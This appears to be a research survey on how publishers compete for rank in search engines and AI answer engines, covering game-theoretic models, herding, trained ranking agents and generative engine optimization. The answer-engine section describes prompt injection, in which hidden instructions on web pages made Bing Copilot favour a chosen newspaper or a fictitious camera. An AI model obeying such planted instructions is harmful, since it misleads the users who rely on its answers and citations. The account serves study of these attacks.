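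where *D*(*k*) is the share of searches that are about topic *k*. Only first place counts, because users pay most of their attention to the top result.

Most search methods are based on the probability ranking principle (PRP), under which a search engine lists pages in order of how likely they are to be relevant. For a fixed set of pages, this order gives users the best possible results if they all value the same things and one page's usefulness doesn't depend on the others. The argument leaves out what publishers will write after they see the ranking.

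Suppose 60% of the people who search for "jaguar" want the animal and 40% want the car. Three publishers each write one page, about either the animal or the car, and want it to rank first as often as possible. Under the probability ranking principle (PRP), an animal page always ranks above a car page. The ranker breaks ties at random.

The search engine could instead put an animal page first in 60% of searches and a car page first in 40%, as long as both kinds exist. The table gives each publisher's share of first places under the two rules.

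| Car pages | PRP: each animal page | PRP: each car page | Shared: each animal page | Shared: each car page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | – | 0.33 | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | – | 0.33 | – | 0.33 |

Under the PRP, a page about the car gets nothing as long as another publisher writes about the animal, so all three publishers write about the animal. The 40% of users who want the car find no page about it, however far down the list they read.

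When first place is shared, one publisher can raise its share from a third to 0.4 by switching to a page about the car. The other two then get 0.3 each. Neither will also switch, because two publishers with car pages would get only 0.2 each. This is an equilibrium, and everyone who reads the whole list finds what they want.

Sharing is worse for people who read only the first result. The ranker has no information about which meaning a particular user has in mind, so the top page is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, compared with 0.6 under the PRP. If a share *q* of users read the whole list, sharing satisfies a fraction 0.52 + 0.48*q* of all users. This is higher than under the PRP when more than one user in six reads the whole list.

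Sharing also requires enough publishers. If there are only two and both write about the animal, each gets 50% of the first places, and one that switched to the car would get only 40%. With *n* publishers all writing about the same meaning, one gains by switching to a neglected meaning only if that meaning's share of first places is greater than 1/*n*.

### Why broad pages disappear

Ben Basat and colleagues model queries that each have one meaning, which excludes ambiguous ones like "jaguar". They measure the damage by the "price of anarchy", the most value publishers could provide to users divided by the value they provide in the worst equilibrium.

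Suppose two-thirds of searches are about topic A and one-third about topic B, and there are two publishers. Under the PRP, both can end up writing about A, where each gets one-third of the searches. Switching to B would also get a publisher one-third, so neither has a reason to move. Together they serve only two-thirds of users when they could have served everyone, so the price of anarchy is 1.5. Ben Basat and colleagues prove that no other ranking rule can do better when there are two publishers who write equally well about everything and each page covers only one topic.

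That changes when a page can cover two topics. Suppose a reader gets 0.9 as much value from a page about both A and B as from a page about only the topic they want. Under the PRP, the single-topic page always ranks higher. A publisher who switched from an A page to a mixed page would lose every search for A and earn only 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 from searches for B, so both publishers keep writing about A.

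Now suppose the ranker puts a mixed page above an A page in 40% of searches for A. Against a rival with an A page, a mixed page earns 0.9 × (0.4 × 2/3 + 1/3) = 0.54, more than the 1/3 that a second A page would earn. Once both publishers have mixed pages, each earns 0.45, and going back to an A page would earn only 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. People searching for A get slightly less than before, but people searching for B get something useful instead of nothing. Total value to users rises from 0.67 to 0.9.

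Kurland and Tennenholtz describe how this loss would happen. A publisher's page has one section on a common topic and another on a subject nobody else covers. The page ranks poorly for the common topic, so the publisher deletes the unusual section to make the page more focused. The page may then rank better, but the information in that section is gone from the web.

Differences in skill can do further damage. Suppose one publisher can write a page worth 0.50 on topic A or 0.51 on topic B, and a rival can write only about B, at 0.50. The first publisher chooses B and outranks the rival. Users get 0.51 in total, but would have had 1.00 if the first publisher had written about A. Ben Basat and colleagues show that in cases like this the price of anarchy under the PRP can come arbitrarily close to 2. For two publishers, they find a rule that limits it to 1.683 by tossing a coin when two pages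 are close in quality.

These results are more worrying because the model optimistically assumes that a publisher earns exactly as much as its readers benefit. On the real web, a page can earn money from advertising even if it disappoints the people who open it.

### Copying the winner

Real publishers don't know the ranking rule, but they can see which page came first. A losing publisher can reasonably guess that a page more like the winner's would rank higher.

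Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, tested this by having students compete for rank. The students revised their documents over several rounds without being told how the ranker worked. They mainly mimicked previous winning documents, a behavior known as herding, and the range of content shrank. Raifer and colleagues also showed that herding makes sense when publishers don't know how the ranker works. In their model, it leads to an equilibrium in which each publisher minimizes its maximum possible regret.

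Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) found that mimicry persisted when writers competed on several related queries at once, though it was somewhat weaker if the writers could use generative AI tools. They also proved that such contests do not always have an equilibrium.

The controlled contest was small and used students instead of commercial publishers, so it is hard to say how strong herding is on the web. Researchers use such contests because web pages change for many reasons and search companies keep their query records private. According to Kurland and Tennenholtz, a study of old web page snapshots found signs that similar copying may occur on the web.

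Herding gives the ranker a lot of influence over what people write. If a page with a false claim reaches the top, other publishers may copy the claim along with the page's other features, since they can't tell which ones earned the rank. Later contests between students showed that a search engine could deliberately steer what publishers wrote by choosing what to place first. Copying can also leave the collection with less material relevant to a query than it had at the start.

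### Do the pages ever settle?

Publishers who keep rewriting their pages to rank higher waste effort, and users may not find the same information twice. An equilibrium, in which no publisher gains by rewriting again, would reduce both problems. Theorists have come to different conclusions about whether publishers would reach one, depending on how they describe a page.

*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, 2018) models publishers who choose from a fixed list of topics and can't change how well they write about each one. It proves that under the probability ranking principle (PRP), publishers who switch topics one at a time, and only when the change benefits them, always stop switching eventually. This is a good argument for the PRP, because some other ranking rules don't guarantee this.

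Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023), in *The Search for Stability*, let publishers make changes of any size. Each page is a point in a space where similar pages are close together, and the ideal answer to a query is another point. Every publisher begins with the page it would most like to publish, and pays a cost for moving away from it:

*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *λ* *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ⁰)

Here *r*ᵢ is the probability that publisher *i* comes first, *x*ᵢ⁰ is its original page, *x*ᵢ is its current page, *d* is the distance between them, and *λ* is how much the publisher minds the change.

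A simple case shows why the PRP fails here. Suppose two publishers both start at 0 on a line, the ideal page is at 1, *λ* is 0.6 and *d* is the squared distance. The contest could go like this:

1. Both stay at 0, come first half the time and earn 0.5 each.
2. One moves to 0.1. It now always comes first, at a cost of only 0.006.
3. The other moves to 0.2 and takes first place. They keep overtaking each other until one reaches 1.
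4. Drawing level at 1 would earn the rival 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so it goes back to 0 and earns nothing.
5. The winner no longer needs such a relevant page. It moves most of the way back too, and the race starts again.

Users get excellent pages at the height of each race and much worse ones after it. Madmon and colleagues simulated 500 contests between two publishers, with random starting points, for each value of *λ*. Under the PRP, most contests never settled. Nearly all of those that did settle stopped immediately, because neither publisher could gain from a single step.

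The PRP gives everything to whichever page is slightly better. Madmon and colleagues tried two rules that reward relevance more gradually. One, called softmax, gives each page a chance of coming first in proportion to e^(−*βd*), where *d* is now the page's distance from the ideal answer and *β* sets how sharply the rule favours closer pages. With *β* = 5, a page at a distance of 0.10 would come first 52.5% of the time against a page at 0.12, whereas under the PRP it would always come first. A tiny improvement therefore gains a page little, so publishers have less reason to keep overtaking each other.

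All the main simulations with softmax reached a stable state. When *β* was 5 or 10, users also got more relevant results on average than under the PRP, although the PRP is better for any fixed set of pages. Publishers did worse because they moved further from their original pages. But softmax does not guarantee stability. Madmon and colleagues found a case with *β* = 5 in which two publishers could repeat the same cycle of changes forever.

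The other rule is linear, and it always leads to an equilibrium:

*r*ᵢ = 1/*n* + *a* × (average distance of the other pages − distance of page *i*)

All distances are measured from the ideal answer. Under this rule, a publisher's best page doesn't depend on what the others do, so there is no race. But *a* can't exceed 1/*n* without making some probabilities negative, so a publisher gains very little from being relevant when there are many publishers. With squared distances and *λ* = 0.5, each of two publishers would move halfway from its original page to the ideal one, while each of a hundred would move only 2% of the way. The linear rule might suit a niche with a few specialists, but would be a poor way to rank pages on a popular subject.

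In these simulations, publishers know both the ranking rule and what users want. Real publishers have to guess, which could slow the race or just make it less predictable.

### Variety can prevent stability

Search engines can also reward variety directly by using a diversified ranking, which fills the list from the top and chooses each page partly for what it adds to the pages already chosen. Earlier work found that this reduces herding. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can also leave the publishers without any equilibrium.

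The study covers two established ranking methods. xQuAD favours pages that address parts of the query not covered by the pages above them, while xMMR favours pages that differ from those above them. The results depend on the number of publishers and on whether users' interests are spread symmetrically around an average.

| Method | Users' interests | Publishers | Is there an equilibrium? | Do the pages differ? |
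|---|---|---|---|---|
| xQuAD | Symmetric | Any number | Always | No, all are identical |
| xQuAD | Asymmetric | 3 or more | Not guaranteed | – |
| xMMR | Any | 2 | Always | Yes |
| xMMR | Any | 3 or more | Not guaranteed | Yes, if there is one |

In the first row, xQuAD leads every publisher to write the same page, even though it was designed to promote variety. When interests are symmetric, each publisher's best choice is the page that matches the average interest, whatever the others write. xQuAD rewards a page for covering a neglected interest, but it still gives some credit to an exact copy.

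For the second row, they give an example with three publishers in which 75% of users want one thing and 25% want another. It resembles the "jaguar" case, which did settle when first place was shared, but these publishers can blend the two topics in any proportion instead of having to choose one. Whatever pages the three publishers have, at least one can gain by changing its blend.

The proof doesn't show how quickly the pages would change, or whether users would notice. It also covers only equilibria in which each publisher sticks to one page, and it assumes that publishers know exactly how the ranker works. For xMMR with three publishers, the argument relies partly on numerical calculation.

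Reinman and colleagues also propose an alternative ranking method that scores each page by the benefit a user would get from it in the next position, given the pages above it. Publishers in the model earn that same benefit, so what improves their rank also improves their payoff, and an equilibrium always exists. If users value novelty, the equilibrium pages also differ from one another. But a search engine would have to measure that benefit correctly, and real publishers often earn money from something else.

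### Language models as publishers

Contests between people are slow and expensive to repeat, so researchers have begun using language models as the publishers. Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, built a simulator for such contests and used it to produce 22 sets of them. Each set had 30 games of 30 rounds, with one query per game. Four or five copies of one small model competed in each game, with personas such as "English teacher" to make them behave differently. After every round, the models saw how earlier documents had ranked, then revised their own.

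They compared two of these sets, both using Llama 3.1, with a contest in which four students competed for seven rounds on each of 15 queries.

| | Students | Llama 3.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Different documents in round seven, out of four | 3.8 | 3.6 and 3.75 |
| Quality of the top document, out of 3 | 2.05–2.15 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Wins by the best player, relative to chance | 2.62 times | 1.4 times |

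Winning documents became more alike over time in all the contests, and the agents' documents were more alike than the students'. But the difference in outright copying by round seven was small. The simulator can demote players for copying, an idea its makers took from contests between people, so fear of a penalty may have deterred some students. The agents also ran on the same model, which would make their writing similar even if they ignored one another.

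The human judges rated the agents' documents as better than the students', though slightly less relevant. Wins were also more evenly spread among the agents. The best student in a game typically won between 4 and 5 of the 7 rounds, while the best agent won between 10 and 11 of 30. Publishers have a harder time staying ahead when they all use the same tool.

The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of ranker. In games with five copies of Gemma 2, only about half the documents still differed from one another by the end. Replacing the ranker, even with one that matched words instead of meaning, changed little. If this is also true of larger models, a search engine may have trouble preventing herding by switching to another relevance-based ranker. None of the rankers rewarded variety, so the experiment doesn't show whether one that did would have helped.

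Mordo and colleagues also tried telling the agents not to copy. The agents then produced more distinct documents, but quality and relevance were lower in most rounds. Winning documents often contain something useful, so banning copying can hurt readers too.

### Training an agent to win

*RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to rank well, whereas the simulator's agents had only instructions to guide them. It used pairs of documents that a ranker had placed first and last, and trained a model to become more likely to write the top-ranked document than the bottom-ranked one. One version used pairs from rewrites produced without competition, and another used pairs from 450 simulated games in which copies of the model competed for 30 rounds.

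They then tested one trained agent against four untrained ones in games on 50 new queries. An agent would win 20% of rounds by chance.

| Trained agent | Source of training pairs | Rounds won against different models | Rounds won against the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Competition | 60% | 75% |
| Mistral | No competition | 29% | 58% |
| Gemma | Competition | 34% | 54% |
| Qwen | Competition | 33% | 49% |
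| Llama | Competition | 24% | 59% |

Mistral was the weakest of the four models before training, but its trained version did best. Learning from a contest helped it far more than learning only what the ranker preferred, so part of its skill lay in responding to rivals. The 60% is the best result, though, and isn't typical. Against different models, the trained Llama won 24%, the same as its strongest untrained rival.

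A publisher can train such an agent without access to the actual search engine. Mistral agents trained on the Contriever ranker won 44% to 58% of rounds under three rankers they had not trained on. But agents trained on another ranker, E5, won only 27% to 29% of rounds under different ones.

In the first round of the games, the trained agent's documents were significantly more relevant than its rivals', but by round 30 the rivals had closed much of the gap by converging on the same relevant content. Competition helped readers in this case because the ranker's scoring matched human judgments of relevance closely enough.

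The gain to publishers is much less secure, because there is only one first place per round. If all five agents had the same training, each would again win 20% of rounds on average. Mordo and colleagues ran games with several trained agents and found that the documents became more alike, while overall ranking performance did not change significantly. As in the lamp sellers' game, each publisher has a reason to buy an advantage that disappears when the others buy it too. Publishers who can't afford the training would fall behind, as Kurland and Tennenholtz warned before such agents existed.

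All these agents used small models, with fewer than ten billion parameters, and wrote texts of about 150 words. Stronger models would probably find more ways to rank highly, but these experiments can't show whether such models would also herd more.

### The contest on the open web

Commercial publishers were competing in this way long before language models. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) followed the results for 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. They looked for affiliate links, which earn a publisher a commission when a reader buys something. Only a small share of the product reviews on the web used such links, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Higher-ranked pages tended to be more heavily optimised and showed signs of poorer writing.

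Search engines updated their rankings to remove review spam, but the spam repeatedly returned, so the improvement was mostly temporary. The study predates most of the growth in AI-written pages and covers product reviews, which are an unusually profitable kind of page, but it is still a useful record of how publishers respond to a change in ranking.

In March 2024 Google introduced a rule against "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than to help users. The rule applies whether people or software wrote the pages. Google had previously focused on automatically generated content, which had become hard to identify. Google said its efforts, including changes to its ranking, left 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content in its results, but outsiders cannot check that figure. Google still needed further spam updates, including one that ran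 from 26 August to 22 September 2025.

Such updates bring temporary relief because they change which pages rank well without changing what a publisher gains by ranking well. Once publishers work out what now ranks well, they have the same reason as before to produce it. The relief may still be worth having, since each update makes some old spam worthless and forces spammers to pay for new pages, but that cost falls as AI writing gets cheaper. The rule also can't prevent herding, because three honest publishers who all write about the animal aren't abusing anything.

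Estimates of how much of the web is AI-written vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. In 2025 the SEO company Ahrefs looked for pages with any AI-written text, while the marketing firm Graphite counted articles that were mostly AI-written.

| | New pages or articles | Those that rank in Google |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI text (Ahrefs) | 74% | 87% |
| Mostly AI text (Graphite) | About 50% | 14% |

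Both companies used AI detectors, which make mistakes, and both sell services to publishers who want to rank well. The figures are from 2025, so the shares may have changed.

The two rows can both be true if many successful publishers use AI to help with pages that people still largely write. Articles that are mostly AI-written seem to do much worse, since they made up about half of what publishers produced but only a seventh of what ranked. Google's filters and the age of the pages may each explain some of that difference. Pages that rank well have often been online for years, and many were written before language models were in common use.

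## Do publishers gain when all of them court AI answer engines?

An answer engine, such as ChatGPT with search or Google's AI Overviews, retrieves web pages and has a language model write an answer that cites some of them. Publishers have begun rewriting their pages so that these answers cite or recommend them more, a practice called generative engine optimization (GEO). An ordinary search ranking always puts some page first, but an answer engine can cite several pages or recommend nothing, so publishers as a group can lose in ways that an ordinary ranking doesn't allow.

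The most quoted claim for GEO is that it makes a page up to 40% more visible. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a critical survey of 45 studies, traces this figure to the paper that gave GEO its name. In that paper's experiment, GPT-3.5 answered each question from five web pages, one of which had been rewritten. Adding quotations to that page raised its share of the answer, measured with more weight on earlier words, from 19.3% to 27.2%. The five shares add up to 100%, so the other four pages together lost as much as the rewritten page gained.

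### How an answer engine chooses its sources

Martinez breaks the process into steps:

1. The engine decides whether to search the web at all.
2. If it searches, it retrieves a set of candidate pages.
3. It ranks them and puts the best few into the language model's input.
4. The model writes the answer and attaches citations.

A page has to get through every step, so its chance of a citation is a product:

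P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved, given a search) × P(cited, given retrieval)

In one study that Martinez cites, ChatGPT searched the web in 42.2% of runs. Suppose a page appears in 10% of those searches, and the model cites it half the time when it appears. Its overall chance of being cited is 0.422 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 2%. Most GEO research measures only the last factor, the citation rate for pages that appear. Raising that rate from 50% to 70% would bring the overall chance to about 3%.

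An ordinary ranker mostly scores each page separately. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, points out that the language model in an answer engine reads the retrieved pages together, so the text of one page can change how it treats the rest. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, demonstrated this with invented news sites, hiding instructions on one page that favoured a newspaper on a different page. In up to 25% of trials, Microsoft's Bing Copilot then cited only that newspaper. The attack worked best when the page with the instructions came last in the results. In 80% of the successful trials Bing never mentioned that page, so a reader checking the citations would have found nothing wrong.

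### Four rival products

Nestaas and colleagues also created pages for fictitious cameras and asked Bing to choose between a fictitious camera and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the fictitious camera 34.0% of the time. After they added hidden instructions to the fictitious camera's page, the rate rose to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

They then tested four competing listings and varied how many of them manipulated the engine. An honest seller could get more recommendations by joining in, however many rivals already had. But each additional manipulator reduced everyone's recommendations, and all four sellers ended up with fewer than when nobody manipulated the engine. The lamp sellers faced the same dilemma, but this test used a commercial search product. Part of the loss came from answers that recommended nothing. Claude 3 Opus,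 tested through the answer engine Perplexity, often refused to choose when given several manipulated pages.

These results are dated because the companies have changed their products since 2024, and Microsoft said at the time that it was adding protections. Nestaas and colleagues told the engines to search the team's own test site, which real customers wouldn't do. However, a hidden footnote about their laboratory did influence answers to a general query. Their pages relied mainly on prompt injection, a much cruder method than most GEO.

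### When would two sellers hold back?

The same sellers compete every week, so each might hold back from manipulation for fear that the others will retaliate. Hu models this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two equal sellers who share a market worth 1 per round. An attempt at manipulation costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. If only one attempt succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, the answers get worse, some customers leave, and the sellers split a market worth *β* < 1. If neither succeeds, they split the full market.

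This gives four payoffs:

- Both hold back: *R* = 1/2
- Manipulating while the other holds back: *T* = 1/2 + *p*/2 − *c*
- Holding back while the other manipulates: *S* = (1 − *p*)/2
- Both manipulate: *Q* = 1/2 − (1 − *β*)*p*²/2 − *c*

Sellers value a payoff in the next round at *δ* times the same payoff now, where *δ* is between 0 and 1. Suppose that one act of manipulation ends the truce for good, and both sellers manipulate in every later round. Holding back forever is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*), while breaking the truce is worth *T* + *δQ*/(1 − *δ*). Holding back is at least as good when

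*R* ≥ (1 − *δ*)*T* + *δQ*

which rearranges to *δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *Q*). Substituting the payoffs gives Hu's condition:

*δ* ≥ (*p* − 2*c*) / (*p* + (1 − *β*)*p*²)

Suppose manipulation costs 0.01, *β* is 0.4, and the search company introduces a defence that cuts the success rate from 80% to 30%.

| | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (*R*) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Manipulating alone (*T*) | 0.89 | 0.64 |
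| Holding back alone (*S*) | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Both manipulate (*Q*) | 0.298 | 0.463 |
| Lowest *δ* at which the truce holds | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The defence makes the truce harder to keep because it shrinks the later loss from cheating more than the immediate gain. The gain falls by 64%, from 0.39 to 0.14, while the loss from the fight that follows falls by 82%, from 0.202 per round to 0.037. With the defence in place, sellers with a *δ* of 0.7 who would otherwise hold back would manipulate, and at least one of them would succeed in 51% of rounds.

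Less patient sellers, with a *δ* of 0.6, would manipulate either way, so for them the defence works as intended and cuts the share of rounds with a successful manipulation from 96% to 51%. A partial defence therefore backfires only if sellers were keeping a truce before it. With these numbers, a stronger defence that cut the success rate below about 6% would make the truce easier to keep than it was at 80%. Raising the cost of manipulation, *c*, is more reliable. At a success rate of 30%, raising *c* from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the threshold from 0.79 to 0.28.

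Hu also argues that capping the success rate of attacks can be futile, because sellers may prefer a moderately effective attack to a very effective one. At a *δ* of 0.7, they would prefer a success rate of about 36%, so a cap of 50% would change nothing. This argument seems doubtful because it assumes that the rival will retaliate at the same moderate strength. If stronger attacks cost no more, each seller does better with the strongest one available, whatever the other does.

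### Two equal sellers who see everything

The defence backfires only if retaliation never ends. Hu also considers tit-for-tat, in which a seller answers one act of manipulation with one of its own and then returns to the truce. The truce then holds if *δ* ≥ 1 − 2*c*/*p*. In the example, the defence would lower this threshold from 0.975 to 0.933, making the truce easier to keep, though sellers would need more patience than under permanent retaliation.

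The truce also requires sellers to be about equally good at manipulation. If one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 30%, the stronger seller earns 0.668 per round when both manipulate, compared with 0.5 under the truce. It therefore has no reason to hold back, however patient it is. A publisher with a better AI agent than its rivals could be in this position.

Adding sellers makes restraint harder too. If we extend the two-seller payoffs to *N* equal sellers, and the market shrinks only when all of their attempts succeed, the condition is

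*δ* ≥ (*p*(*N* − 1) − *cN*) / (*p*(*N* − 1) + (1 − *β*)*p*ᴺ)

At a success rate of 80%, the threshold rises from 0.66 with two sellers to 0.89 with four and 0.98 with ten. It rises because the first seller to cheat takes customers from more rivals, while the chance that everyone succeeds and spoils the market gets smaller. Hu finds that restraint becomes easier as the number of attackers grows, because they have to share what they take. But the first seller to break a truce doesn't have to share, so a truce also requires that this gain not be large enough to make cheating worthwhile.

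Detecting cheating may be a bigger obstacle than impatience. A firm that discounts future profits by 10% a year has a weekly *δ* of about 0.998, which is above all of these thresholds. Only the stronger seller in the unequal pair would still refuse. But the weekly figure applies only if a firm can notice cheating within a week, and the model assumes that each seller sees exactly what the other did after every round.

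Real publishers see only their own citations and traffic, and whatever answers they check. In a 45-day study of four engines that Martinez describes, only about 34% to 42% of the sources cited for a question on either of two consecutive days were cited on both (a Jaccard similarity of 0.34 to 0.42). Repeating a question within 24 hours changed the sources about as much. A publisher that disappears from an answer therefore can't tell whether a rival has cheated or the engine has just picked different sources. Hu accepts that such noise would make restraint harder and calls perfect observation a best case.

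New sellers can also enter the market, and a seller with no share yet loses little if a truce collapses. Even where mutual restraint is an equilibrium, so is mutual manipulation, because neither seller gains by stopping alone. The model explains why a truce could fail, but its numbers are illustrative. From published experiments, Hu estimates that the cost of manipulating is between 0.00015 and 0.45 of a round's profit, a range that includes costs low enough to make manipulation irresistible and high enough to make it pointless.

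### Gains that shrink as others join

In most GEO, publishers add statistics, simplify sentences or put a summary at the top of a page, without using hidden commands. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods on more than 1,900 queries in six domains, three involving product recommendations and three involving question answering. It measured success by how many places a page moved up in the order in which the model cited its sources.

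Only three of 54 combinations of method and domain produced a statistically significant gain when a single publisher used the method. All three were in product recommendation, and none appeared when Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced GPT-4o-mini. The best method put a machine-readable summary at the start of a page. For retail products, it improved the page's position in 26.2% of cases, worsened it in 12.8%, and left it unchanged in the rest.

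| Domain | Best rewriting method | Moving the page to the top of the model's input |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | +0.36 places | +2.77 places |
| Video games | +0.24 | +1.89 |
| Books | +0.14 | +1.60 |
| Web questions | +0.10 | +0.87 |
| News | 0.00 | +0.70 |
| Debate | +0.32 | +1.54 |

Being first in the model's input helped far more than any rewriting. That order is usually set by a ranking done before the model answers, so publishers who court answer engines still have to compete in ordinary search.

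Puerto and colleagues then varied the adoption rate, the share of competing publishers that use a method. They tested the two most successful methods in retail and video games, with GPT-4o-mini. Early adopters gained the most. The average gain per adopter shrank steadily as others joined, and approached zero when everyone had adopted.

The average gain disappears once every publisher adopts the method, largely because of how success was measured. In a fixed list of pages, one can move up only if others move down, so the average change across the whole list is zero. When every page in the list uses the method, the average change for adopters is therefore zero too. (This isn't exact for products, because the model recommended only five out of about ten.) The experiment also shows that the gain starts to shrink with the second adopter, so a publisher can't count on keeping an advantage until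 the method becomes universal.

In this zero-sum contest, one player's gains equal the others' losses. By contrast, when Nestaas and colleagues tested four listings, the total number of recommendations fell. When everyone adopts ordinary GEO, publishers on average end up where they started, but have paid for the rewriting.

### Can a publisher afford to stay out?

*Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to publishers who don't optimise their pages while others do. Each of its 1,000 test questions came with five pages. The researchers focused on one page and rewrote up to four of its competitors using a mixture of methods. They also trained a small model to read the competing pages and choose the best combination of rewriting strategies, from a set of 15, for the remaining page.

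| Method used on the fifth page | Share of answer, no rivals rewritten | Average share, 0–80% of pages rewritten | Faithfulness to original | Coverage of key points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 18.0% | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| Adding quotations | 22.0% | 19.6% | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| AutoGEO | 27.2% | 24.8% | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| AgenticGEO | 28.0% | 25.2% | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Their trained model | 32.6% | 29.9% | 4.9 | 7.5 |

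An unchanged page lost visibility when its competitors optimised. Every method in the table did better than no rewriting, so a publisher had a reason to optimise at least some of the time. But when all four competitors had optimised, pages that used a single method, such as adding quotations, got a smaller share of visibility than an unchanged page had before anyone optimised, despite the extra work.

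The trained model's share fell by only 11.4% as competition increased, but all its competitors were older methods. As with the agents trained to win ranking contests, its advantage would disappear if every publisher had the same tool, and the average share would return to 20%.

These large gains don't necessarily contradict C-SEO Bench, because the two experiments measure different things. Sourirajan and colleagues mainly measure how much of the answer draws on a page, while Puerto and colleagues measure how early the page appears. A rewritten page can give a model more text to use without making the model put that page first.

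### Do readers lose anything?

C-SEO Bench tracks which publisher gets cited and does not measure the quality of the answers, so it doesn't show that readers are worse off. If every shop rewrote its product pages in the same way, no shop would gain on the others. Customers would be better informed if the new pages were clearer, but they would learn nothing if the claims only sounded more authoritative.

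The table gives some evidence for both possibilities. Pages optimised with the trained model led to answers that covered more key points, scoring 7.5 compared with 6.6 for the originals. The optimised pages also departed much further from the original text, and their faithfulness score fell from 8.3 to 4.9. Some of the added material may be true, but the faithfulness score measures distance from the original page, so it can't separate a useful new fact from an invented one. Sourirajan and colleagues told the rewriting model not to invent quotations, sources or figures, but did not check how often the rewrites complied.

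Repeated rewrites may also do more damage than a single one. In a five-round simulation in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026), unsupported claims built up as publishers kept adapting.

### What a test of one publisher can't show

A page that gains visibility through generative engine optimization (GEO) takes it from other pages. Martinez therefore argues that testing a method on one publisher can't predict what will happen once the method is common, and recommends repeating each test with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the documents rewritten.

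Most tests also begin after retrieval, with the page already in the model's input. SAGEO Arena, a test environment with 171,003 documents and 2,700 queries, includes retrieval and ranking, which Martinez considers an important correction. Rewriting only the main text of pages made them about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 and 16% less likely to reach the top 10 after a second ranking. Final citations fell by 6%. A publisher could therefore lose citations by using a method that succeeds in a standard GEO test, because fewer of its pages would reach the model.

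Evidence that GEO brings visitors is weaker still. Martinez describes one website where visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after some of its pages were optimised. Visits to the unchanged pages rose 3.5-fold over the same period because ChatGPT was growing. After allowing for this growth, the researchers estimated that the changes had multiplied visits by 1.82. Under a stricter test, ordinary fluctuations would produce such a result about 16% of the time. Across all 45 studies, Martinez found no method that had a stable effect over time and on several platforms, either on whether engines find a page or on what readers do next.

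### Live answer engines in 2026

A publisher without competitors can strongly influence AI answers. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a post that named him the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs, based on a championship he had made up. *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source*, an opinion article in Search Engine Journal, reports that Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours, while Claude was not. Hardly anyone else had written about the subject, so the engines had little to compare the post with. The case shows how easily a false claim can get into an answer, but not what happens when many publishers compete for the same question.

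Commercial publishers use the same approach on crowded subjects. PPC Land reports that a company could get AI Overviews to call it "the best" in its category by publishing an article making that claim, even on its own website. In an Ahrefs study of more than 26,000 ChatGPT sources, cited by Search Engine Journal, lists of the "best" products or services made up nearly 44% of the cited page types. Some were written by companies that ranked themselves first, but the figure doesn't show how many, or whether ChatGPT followed their rankings. If ten shoe companies each publish a list with their own shoes at the top, an engine that names one winner will leave out the other nine.

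Google evidently considers this a problem. On 15 May 2026 it revised its spam policy to state that the rules cover its AI answers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). Google now lists "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses" as an example of spam.

Publishers also have to compete on several engines at once. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) compared Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Google's chatbot Gemini, and found an average Jaccard similarity below 0.2 between their sources. Engines also differ in how much the pages they cite influence their answers. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) estimated this influence for each cited page, and the average score was 0.27 for ChatGPT and about 0.06 for both Google and Perplexity. A method that succeeds on one engine may therefore do little on another. This could slow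 the spread of any one method, but it also means that publishers who want to appear on every engine have to pay for several kinds of optimisation.

Live engines make mistakes that readers could miss, but these are hard to blame on GEO. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, broke AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. Yet the cited sites were generally more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results, and a site's quality had little to do with whether its pages supported the claims. Some of the errors probably arise when the model writes the answer, and those would remain even if every publisher stopped optimising.

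A citation may be worth little to a publisher. In the same audit, well over half of the pages that AI Overviews cited carried display advertising, which earns money only when people visit. A reader satisfied with the answer may never click through, and the publisher then earns no ad revenue from the citation.

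## What do simulations show when agents adapt for many rounds?

In most experiments on answer engines, researchers rewrite a page once and measure what it gains, but real publishers keep rewriting in response to one another. Observing this on the open web would take months, and many other things would change in the meantime, so researchers simulate it instead.

### Twenty rounds of copying the winners

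Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated publishers who keep adjusting their pages to suit a language model that ranks them. They took pages from C-SEO Bench for 20 queries in each of six domains, with 5 to 10 competing pages per query. The simulation then repeated this loop for 20 rounds:

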